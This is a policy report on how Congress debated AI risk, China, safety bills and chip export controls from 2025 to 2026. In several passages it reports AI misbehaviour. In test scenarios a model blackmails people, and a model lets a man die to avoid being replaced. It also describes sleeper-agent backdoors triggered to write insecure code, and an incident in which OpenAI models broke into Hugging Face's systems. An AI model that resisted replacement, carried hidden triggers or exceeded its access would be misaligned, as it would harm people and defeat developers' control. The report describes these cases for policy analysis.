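Fourteen of the sixteen members asked questions; Carlos Gimenez and Greg Stanton did not speak. The table counts a member under an argument if at least one of the member's questions centered on that argument, so some members appear more than once.

| Argument | Members | Who | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 6 | LaHood, Johnson, Torres, Nunn, Tokuda, Moran | Johnson asked whether getting safety right would cost America the race |
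| Denial | 5 | Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi, Torres, Hinson, Moran | Moolenaar asked how much it mattered to stop chip smuggling |
| Loss of control | 4 | Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda, Moran | Dunn asked whether he should worry about a model that blackmails in tests |
| Agreement | 1 | Moulton | Moulton asked which norms an international agreement should contain |
| None of these | 3 | Carson, Brown, Khanna | Brown asked which workers AI would displace |

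**Loss of control.** Two Republicans and two Democrats raised this concern. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, said he did not like the idea that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data. Clark told him not to worry, because companies study such behaviour and publish what they find. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said a developer could plant such a "sleeper agent", set to write insecure code when given a trigger word, and that checking one model for it would take an Anthropic team a month. Dunn said he was not sure he felt much better.

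A sleeper agent does exactly what the person who planted its trigger wanted, so it is a reason to distrust a foreign supplier, whereas the blackmail is a reason to distrust the technology. Dunn treated the two as one worry, and Clark's answers moved the conversation from an American model to Chinese ones.

Krishnamoorthi described another Anthropic experiment, in which a model called Alex learned that a man called Kyle wanted to replace it. The model let Kyle die when it had the chance. Clark began to explain that researchers deliberately create extreme situations, but confirmed the result when Krishnamoorthi pressed him.

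Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, made the argument most fully. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, whether that would endanger everyone even if America managed its own well, and whether a failure in any country, including America, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had already spent most of her time on budget cuts and energy, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

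Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that what members had heard must have "scared the hell out of" many of them, and concluded that America had to win. He thought safety and speed were in conflict and asked Clark how much getting safety right would slow the country down. Clark replied that people buy cars because they have airbags and seat belts, and that so far he saw no trade-off. Johnson said he wanted to believe it. He then asked Mahnken, who said that too much stress on safety would "absolutely" slow America down. Mahnken also said he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation, but gave no evidence for this.

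Clark weakened his answer to Johnson later in the hearing. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked him whether some high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory checks by outsiders. Clark replied that the question illustrated the difficulty of weighing safety against moving as fast as possible, and that it was too early to decide. Both answers can be true, because reliability helps a company sell its product while a legal duty to pass tests can delay the release. But Johnson had asked about legal requirements, and Clark had answered about reliability. Mowshowitz, who wants much stronger safeguards, thought Clark should simply have said yes to Khanna.

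Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, repeated the commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project and wanted America to pursue AI dominance with the same urgency. Clark thought the analogy was partly wrong because private companies had built frontier AI, but agreed that the country needed domestic energy and computing power. Torres then said that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added little more than 50, and attacked a Republican plan to repeal tax credits for clean energy. Like Kathy Castor a year later, he cited China in defence of a programme he already supported.

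Questions about denying China access to American AI technology produced the least disagreement. Clark told Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi that the competition depended on computing power and that America should not sell it to China. When Hinson asked about espionage, Beall pointed out two gaps in the export controls: restricted chips could be rented through cloud services, and American open-weight models could be downloaded freely.

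Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like a Geneva Convention for extreme uses of AI, but he said America had to win the race first because it would be hard to regulate from behind. Mahnken answered that the world was very far from such an agreement. Beall said America should know what it wanted on three subjects: the nuclear balance, weapons that kill without human direction, and superintelligence. Moulton's time ran out before Beall could say what America should ask for. Khanna did not raise a treaty with China at the hearing, though he later set out principles for one.

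Other readers of the transcript would get different counts. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is the hardest member to classify. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter written that week, reports that he asked about the risks of automated AI research. He did say that AI would soon do its own research in ways people sometimes can't control, but he asked how America could best use that ability while keeping it from China, a question that combines the race and denial arguments. Without Moran, the loss-of-control count falls from four to three. Including both Moran and Khanna's question about outside checks raises it to five.

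The race row changes most when the count includes everything members said, not just their questions. Eleven of the fourteen members, including Moulton and Tokuda, spoke of winning a race or competition with China, while André Carson, Dunn and Khanna did not. The hearing's title and the committee's purpose encouraged such language, so it is weak evidence of what each member believed.

### Clark's answers in September

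In written answers dated 10 September 2025, Clark replied to follow-up questions from Moulton and from Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat who is not listed as present at the June hearing. The answers include no reply to Tokuda.

Moulton asked which norms on the military use of AI were most important and should be non-negotiable, and how America could establish them. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) recommended keeping a person involved in high-risk decisions and described Anthropic's own rules for its customers. To spread such norms, he advised Congress to strengthen export controls, speed up the use of AI by American security agencies, and give permanent legal status to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests models. He said the controls would preserve America's bargaining position. None of the three steps involves bargaining with China,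 so his answer was about restricting and outcompeting China rather than reaching an agreement with it.

Stevens overstated Anthropic's results when she wrote that American models such as Claude "consistently refuse" dangerous requests. Clark repeated the figures without correcting her. He also wrote that R1 lacked abilities that would create "materially new" security risks. Together with his June testimony, this implies that the danger lies mostly in what later Chinese models might do with equally weak safeguards.

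Clark was more alarmed about chips. In July the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. Clark wrote that large-scale sales would surrender America's most important advantage in 2026 and 2027, just when he expected very powerful AI to arrive. His forecast made the case for denying China chips urgent, because a delay of a year or two matters far more if the decisive systems are that close.

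### The September hearing and Taiwan

Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer in June that members had shown an awareness of AGI that would have been "unthinkable just months ago", though he acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking. AI commentator Peter Wildeford called the hearing the most "AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever held. Mowshowitz quoted Wildeford's judgement but found that most of the talk was still about beating China.

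A second hearing twelve weeks later showed that talk of AGI had spread beyond the China committee. On 17 September, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee discussed the future of AI with six members present (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican in the chair, asked how soon AI would build its own successors. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, read out a passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design still better ones and leave human intelligence far behind.

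Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited Clark's June forecast. He expected AI to match people around 2029 and thought machines would start building their successors within the decade. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the minority's witness, was "far more skeptical" of AGI and wanted Congress to deal first with fraud, bias and lost jobs. Progress since then has been much closer to Hammond's account than to hers.

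Members took up the loss-of-control argument less than they took up the forecasts. When Mace asked Hammond for his biggest concern, he said people might lose control of the AI itself or of how widely powerful abilities spread. She took this to mean hackers attacking every power grid at once. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, asked about energy and said he did not care about the environmental impact because "I want to win". Nobody proposed an agreement with China. Shontel Brown, the only member who attended both hearings, spoke mainly about workers at both.

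Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked what would happen if China took Taiwan. Hammond said that Taiwan made more than 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips and that an invasion would cause a global depression. This exchange was separate from the forecasts of AGI, but a Defense One news report, *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan*, linked the two. It argued that if Beijing expected AGI within four years, its harassment of Taiwan became more menacing, because control of the island might give it a lasting advantage in AI.

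Hammond's testimony weakens that argument. Crane had suggested that China would gain control of the chip factories, and Hammond replied that TSMC, the company that runs them, "would not be long for the world". If so, China would capture no working plants. The link could still hold in a form that neither Crane nor Hammond argued. America's lead depends on Taiwanese chips, so a war that stopped production might hurt America more than China.

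Interest in AGI was also still rare in Congress. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to collect every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. Few members had said anything that took AGI seriously, and those who had did not divide by ideology. It warns that the method is noisy, but the lack of an ideological divide is consistent with the even party split among the June questioners. Together, the paper and the September hearing suggest that the June hearing revealed an existing minority in both parties who took AGI seriously but did not persuade other members.

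Fear of AI spread further in 2026. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable that April, where Beall appeared and lawmakers voiced their anxieties. McGuire now worried that a model might reach its own moral conclusion and refuse to let American forces use lethal force. He feared losing control, whereas in September he had mainly wanted to win. The roundtable was one of several possible influences on him, along with another half-year of rapid progress in AI.

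### What became of the bills

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models, on the day of the June hearing. Moolenaar's Chip Security Act was already before the House and, according to Hammond, was still with the Foreign Affairs Committee in mid-September.

The AGI Safety Act appears never to have been introduced. A LessWrong post, *you get to help the agi safety act in congress*, invited readers to help with the bill soon after the hearing and noted that Krishnamoorthi had not yet introduced it. No later introduction is publicly known. He had described only two requirements, that AGI be "aligned with human values" and that it comply with the laws that apply to humans.

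Both would be hard to write into law. Mowshowitz agreed with the aim but said nobody knew how to ensure either. In September, Burlison also questioned how anyone could give values to an AI when people could not agree even on what free speech means. Hammond told him it was an unsolved problem. Since no developer could prove it had met the standard, the act would either have banned AGI or, if regulators accepted a developer's word, changed very little.

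The bills of 2026 propose measures that an inspector could check. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announces a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. In June 2025, Moran, the bill's Republican sponsor, had asked what "red line" China must not cross, and Beall had told him that the danger would begin when an AI could build its own successors. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents a bill to monitor how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a third bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for finding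 and controlling AI agents.

The sponsors of all three either cited the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 or acted within days of it. That incident therefore explains the timing better than the hearing a year earlier does. Moran is the only member who connects the two, but in 2025 he asked how to keep China from obtaining self-improving AI, while his 2026 bill applies to American companies.

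## The China argument in the fight over AI safety laws

Opponents of AI safety laws argue that rules slow American companies down and so let China take the lead. They had been making this argument for two years when Dusty Johnson asked in June 2025 whether getting safety right would make America lose the race. Since 2025 they have used the argument mostly to support federal preemption of state laws, because several states have passed safety laws for AI developers and Congress has not.

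The China argument is older than the present AI boom. Abiri cites notes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing. The notes described American technology companies as a key national asset and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese ones. The threat to Facebook came from competition law and had nothing to do with AI.

### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

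Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines 15 hours of testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held while Democrats controlled the chamber. Leach marked passages that expressed general ideas about AI and grouped them into themes. Speakers often said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building it. Leach calls this last belief AI nationalism. She concludes that industry witnesses introduced these ideas and senators took them up.

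William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to weigh security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Rijul Gupta, who runs the AI company Deep Media, warned against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation. The senators Leach quotes on this theme are all Democrats. Chris Coons of Delaware, for example, worried that Beijing was building Communist Party values into its AI, and wanted American AI to strengthen open markets and democracy.

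These remarks don't all make the same argument. Dally feared losing a lead, Gupta feared that America would come to resemble China, and Coons did not object to rules at all. Leach worked alone, did not count how often each theme occurred, and began with the suspicion that industry shapes how legislators understand AI. Her paper is good evidence that the idea was in circulation and that Democrats used it too, but it cannot show how common it was. Abiri reports the plainest version, in which the technology industry's main trade group told another Senate hearing in 2023 that too much regulation would hand an advantage to "authoritarian nations".

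### After DeepSeek

Gupta had used China as an example of too much regulation, but by April 2025 speakers in the House were describing it as a rival with too little. DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January, and on 8 April a subcommittee of the House Science Committee held a hearing about the company. Hendrix and Lennett's *Transcript* (2025) records Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the hearing, saying that America could not afford burdensome rules while competitors like China raced ahead "with fewer constraints".

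Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said he was stunned by how fast China had caught up, and asked Congress to override or freeze almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals. He said "China wins" if fear-based policies hold back American developers.

The proposals could not explain DeepSeek's progress, which had stunned Thierer. He said that most of the bills were still pending, so DeepSeek had caught up while American developers faced very few rules. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had another explanation. DeepSeek had bought powerful Nvidia chips during a year when a badly drawn export rule allowed their sale, and its chief executive had named export controls as his biggest problem. Allen's account does not refute Thierer's warning, which was about the future.

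Obernolte's claim about Chinese constraints was doubtful. As Abiri points out, China has required security assessments of generative AI services since July 2023, and regulators held back the search company Baidu's chatbot for about six months. Beijing had dropped a stricter licensing plan from the draft of those rules, and some scholars think this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. Even so, Chinese developers faced binding national rules, unlike their American competitors.

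Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to win the AI race. She blamed the administration for endangering that goal by firing scientists and cancelling grants. She did not defend every state law, and said she had helped persuade California to back away from a measure she thought would harm innovation. Obernolte agreed with Thierer about the states but said Congress would have to pass its own rules first, because it "can't preempt something with nothing".

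### From a ten-year ban to a federal minimum

Six weeks later, on 22 May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the moratorium said that America would otherwise lose the arms race to China. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the moratorium would have replaced the state laws it covered with essentially nothing. Obernolte supported it, although it was close to what he had warned against.

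In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter version with Ted Cruz and then rejected it, saying it would leave children and artists unprotected. Even Cruz, who had titled his own hearing "Winning the AI Race" two months before, voted to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because the measure was already certain to fail when senators voted. Still, the vote shows that fear of China could not hold a Republican majority together against worries about children and the powers of the states. Supporters next tried to attach preemption to the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, a natural place for a security measure. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this also failed.

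President Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from them. When his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, testified about the administration's AI Action Plan on 14 January 2026, Obernolte opened by saying that the Chinese Communist Party sought to undermine American leadership, and asked for a federal framework to protect that leadership. In Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), Kratsios defends the order on other grounds, saying that a patchwork of state laws favours the largest companies because they can afford the lawyers.

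Lofgren called the order unconstitutional and cited a letter in which a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed federal preemption. She also asked how the US government's purchase of nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel differed from Chinese state capitalism.

Lobbying is an alternative explanation for the push. In March 2025, OpenAI had told the White House that state laws might undermine national security, and Google had asked for preemption. But those submissions did not create Obernolte's support for preemption, because the House AI task force he co-led had already devoted a chapter to it in its December 2024 report.

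On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal rules for AI developers with a three-year suspension of state laws on how companies develop AI models. States would have remained free to regulate how people use AI. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and submit to audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

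Sponsors of the Great American AI Act gave different security reasons for supporting it. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty sets of state laws. Trahan said that AI already threatened national security and that the bill would hold the most powerful systems to account.

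Labour unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. LawAI opposed passing it as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The sponsors split the draft into separate bills because the whole would have gone to as many as eight committees. On 23 July they introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the new version would override only state laws on the catastrophic risks that the bill covers. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, supported the new bill. Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode AI called it "meaningfully better" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

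The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have helped someone make a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count.

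A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its developer must publish a safety plan and hire an independent auditor every year if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. If revenue exceeds $5 billion and spending exceeds $10 billion, assessors licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge whether the company keeps its risks acceptable.

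These definitions and thresholds would work the same way if China had no AI industry. In this part of the bill, the security argument with legal effect is loss of control, since the definitions cover models that escape or deceive their developers. China matters more in the arguments for the bill than in its provisions. However, the bill counts risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it, and the definition does not say which benefits qualify, so a developer could try to include a lead over China.

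In August, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, began pressing for the committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The committee did not meet that timetable. In mid-September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

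The administration preferred to rely on promises from AI companies. In September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, though it left room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves and resisted anything that might hinder them because he regards the industry as critical to global competition. A White House task force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

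Anthropic, which had signed the accord, was also circulating its own bill, and Politico published the confidential draft in October. The Next Web reported that outside evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and that the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. The company has long used the rivalry with China to argue for both government action and restraint. Abiri quotes a March 2025 submission in which Anthropic pointed to China's progress, called for federal agencies to be able to assess powerful AI systems quickly, and asked the White House to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

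Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. Her outline of 19 November would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws at least as protective (Kasanmascheff 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). It would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

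| Measure | State laws displaced | Federal rules offered |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Most state regulation of AI, for ten years | Almost none |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety plans, audits every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on the catastrophic risks that the bill covers | Safety plans, yearly audits, licensed assessors for the largest developers |
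| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal minimum | Wider incident reporting, audits of self-improving AI, power to block dangerous models |

By early December Congress had passed none of the bills. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House had drafted a rival to Trahan's bill, the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had proposed another, the MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, note that none of the three would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The shift followed objections from states, unions and consumer groups, and then an election in which many voters were worried about AI and data centres. There is little sign that legislators had changed their views on China.

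### Would safety rules cost America its lead?

Abiri treats the argument against safety laws as a trade of safety for speed. Abiri disputes its premises that rules slow developers much, that speed secures a lasting lead, and that the lead matters more to security than the harms the rules prevent.

Abiri's evidence that good rules don't have to slow anyone down comes mostly from outside AI. In Britain, financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision won approval 40 per cent faster than usual. American drug regulators cut their median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and gave them more money. IBM says it spends 58 per cent less time clearing outside data because of common standards for recording where data came from.

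These cases compare good rules with clumsy ones. They offer much less evidence on whether good rules are faster than no rules, which is the choice Thierer put to Congress. Firms also volunteer for supervised testing, so the stronger ones may be overrepresented, and the IBM figure is the company's own. Abiri admits that bad regulation does harm, citing the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised costs by more than $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks. The paper's best AI example, Baidu's six-month wait, refutes the idea that Chinese companies face no rules, but it also shows how long a safety review can delay a company. Later reviews were faster, and most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

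How much a law slows developers depends on what it requires. A yearly audit need not delay any particular model, but Schiff's bill would require a licence before release, so the objection has more force against it. Developers seem willing to accept audits. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing, and the companies that signed the White House accord had accepted audits voluntarily.

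Thierer's best reply is that start-ups cannot track hundreds of different legal definitions of AI, and he fears that the confusion will keep new competitors out. That is a good reason for uniform rules but a weak one for opposing safety laws for frontier models, since the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that have spent at least $1 billion. His argument also fits poorly with the June 2026 draft. Thierer thinks that China's strength lies in spreading AI quickly through its economy. State laws on how businesses use AI would hamper that kind of spread most, but the draft left those laws alone and suspended the ones on how developers build models.

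Allen judged at the hearing that the model DeepSeek released in December 2024 matched the best American systems of the middle of that year, which implies an American lead of about six months. If American rules delayed every release by one month and Chinese developers kept the same pace, the lead would shrink to five months. But Obernolte had said that DeepSeek reportedly distilled its models from OpenAI's and that Chinese AI still relied on American innovations. If so, some of the delay would also slow Chinese developers. An American developer could also keep using a new model in its own research while it waited for permission to sell it, unless the law covered internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would.

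Both sides cite the same investment figures. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. Thierer credited America's permissive approach for its lead and wanted more of it. Abiri points out that Chinese models closed most of the gap anyway, because the cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly, developers publish much of their work, and researchers change employers and countries. On these figures, money and freedom from regulation had not preserved the lead, so it is hard to see why modest rules would be to blame for losing it. Allen's testimony suggests that access to chips matters more.

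A supporter of light regulation can answer that a thin lead is easier to lose. If America is only months ahead, a two-month delay is a large loss, and Abiri's own evidence strengthens this argument. The disagreement therefore depends on how much a few months are worth. Abiri concedes that the bargain might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as breakthroughs in defence, but argues that racing without safeguards increases the danger to the country that does it in each of three periods Dario Amodei described to the Senate in 2023. In the near term, unregulated AI helps spread false information and attack computer systems. Later it could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually developers might build systems they cannot control.

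When Abiri wrote, AI did less of the developers' own work than it does now. The Associated Press reports that leading models write their own internal code and that companies leave more of the work to them. That makes it easier to believe that a short lead could grow, but it also strengthens the case for rules. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI Act both address the use of AI to develop AI, and the SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency limit how fast companies' models gain new abilities.

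Darrell Issa, a California Republican, gave another reason for doubt at the April 2025 hearing. He did not believe that China would obey any regulation that Americans obeyed. This is a serious objection to a treaty but a weaker one to a domestic law, because some of the harm would come from American companies. A rule that made OpenAI isolate its tests properly might have protected Hugging Face whatever laws China had.

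### China as a reason for rules

Obernolte cited China both for and against regulation in the same opening statement. He said that if the United States did not set AI standards, China would, and shortly afterward he warned against burdensome rules. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had made much the same argument for setting standards when he launched a framework for AI legislation in June 2023, warning that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead" and set the rules. However, voluntary technical standards can satisfy Obernolte's concern, so his argument does not require a safety law.

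Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes scientific research, argued at the same hearing that safety would help America compete. He said AI agents will soon write software and run parts of the health and energy systems, and developers can hide back doors in these agents that nobody can yet detect. Customers will want agents they can trust, he argued, so the country should aim to have the most secure and reliable AI as well as the best. He asked for federal research to that end, including work on why models behave as they do.

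The evidence that customers will pay for safety is thin. Obernolte cited an evaluation in which DeepSeek was the worst of the models tested at blocking information about biological weapons, and several members worried about the data it sent to China. But R1 overtook ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in American app stores, according to Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the full committee. Consumers choosing a free chatbot may care less about security than a hospital or power company would, so Fist could still be right about the customers he had in mind.

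Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, wanted rules that would bind American companies too. She called DeepSeek's storage of users' data on servers in China a serious vulnerability and asked Congress for a strong data protection law. When Issa complained that China takes everyone's data without paying, she replied that American companies do the same and that the United States had to start with its own conduct. She also told members that DeepSeek published more about how it built its models than some American developers did, and she saw this as a reason for American developers to disclose more.

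By December 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's affair with a suspected Chinese spy had given supporters of regulation a new argument involving China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said his conduct showed why Congress had to pass laws "to protect our nation" instead of trusting technology companies to police themselves. The case bears directly on who should control chip sales. It is weaker evidence for auditing AI models, which Nvidia's export business does not involve, but it does count against relying on executives' promises, as the White House accord largely does.

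## Chip exports to China, from the GAIN AI Act to the Nvidia hearing

Before the Huang affair, Congress had been trying for more than a year to decide by law which AI chips American companies may sell to China. Until then the executive branch had decided almost alone. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the effort to keep advanced chips from China to 2018, and the Export Control Reform Act of that year leaves each licensing decision to the Commerce Department. Members of Congress could object to a sale, but they had no formal part in the decision.

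### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers of AI chips priority over Chinese ones. On 4 September Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed adding that requirement to the defence bill for fiscal 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). Chipmakers would have had to fill outstanding American orders before exporting and could not have offered foreign buyers better prices. The Senate passed the defence bill, including the act, by 77 votes to 20, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*.

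The act's supporters argued mostly about supply, saying that American start-ups and small businesses should not have to wait behind China's technology giants for chips. That position was easy to defend to voters, but it left a gap in the act as a security measure, because a chipmaker that had filled its American orders could still have sold China whatever the Commerce Department would license.

The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Nvidia led a lobbying effort against the act, with White House support, and that negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The Senate's vote gave the act little protection, because senators had voted on a whole defence bill and few would reject it over one clause.

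In December 2025 President Trump cleared Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20 he had allowed in July, with a 25 per cent payment to the US government. In January the Commerce Department issued a rule replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that the administration said the chips were generations behind the latest. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By December 2026 Nvidia was also selling the newer Vera Rubin, which made the administration's description more accurate.

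### The January vote

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) describes the bill as a response to the H200 decision and as a way to give Congress the kind of oversight it has over arms sales. All seven original sponsors were Republicans, like President Trump, who had just approved the sales.

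The committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, despite a prominent opponent in the Trump White House (Roll Call, 2026). The approved text would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years (Bloomberg Government, *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win*, 2026). The committee also voted 47 to 0 that day for a separate bill that would commission a report on China's AI capabilities.

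In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), Mast called the chips "the cutting edge of warfare" and said that Nvidia wanted to sell millions of them to Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent. The Pentagon lists both as companies it believes the Chinese military backs, though most people know Alibaba for online shopping and Tencent for games and messaging. The dispute is over whether selling chips to such companies also helps the Chinese military.

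The older argument about supply continued alongside the new one. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that favours a hard line on China, endorsed the bill partly on the grounds that American firms should not have to wait behind customers in hostile countries. It also said that the bill would apply the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

### One licence under the AI OVERWATCH Act

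The act went through several versions, which differ most on whether Congress could actually stop a sale.

| Version | Can Congress block a single licence? | Chips banned outright |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | Yes, by a joint resolution with fast-track rules | None, but all licences stop until the administration delivers a strategy |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | No | Blackwell-class chips, and most new data-centre chips |
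| House amendment, June 2026 | Yes, by a joint resolution without fast-track rules | The same as in the Senate bill |

Suppose the June version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), were law and Nvidia applied to sell 75,000 H200 chips to Alibaba. Commerce approved an order of that size in 2026.

1. **Application.** Officials check the chip's "total processing performance", which combines its calculating speed with the precision of its numbers. An H200 scores about 16,000. The licence requirement starts at 4,800 for data-centre chips and the outright ban at 21,000, so the application can go forward.
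2. **Certification.** Before approving the sale, officials must certify several things to Congress. They must state that Alibaba "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly, and that the government has no information to the contrary. They must also certify that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips for Americans or the American lead in installed computing power.
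3. **Notice.** Two committees, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, receive the application, the certifications and the analysis behind them. Commerce must then wait 30 days.
4. **Joint resolution.** To block the sale, both houses must pass the same resolution. Without fast-track rules, opponents in the Senate can demand 60 votes to end debate.
5. **Veto.** The president, whose own officials want the sale, can veto the resolution. Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override him.

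If Congress has not enacted the resolution by the thirtieth day, Commerce can issue the licence.

The calendar makes the task harder. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure, or eleven to twelve calendar days. Both houses would have to pass the measure by about day 15 to leave even three days for an override. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. Democrats would therefore need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

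The June text also has a drafting flaw. If Commerce sends a notice between 10 July and 7 September, it must wait 60 days before approving the licence, because Congress is often away then. But the clause on joint resolutions still refers to 30 days. Read literally, the text would give Congress longer notice in summer but no more time to act by joint resolution.

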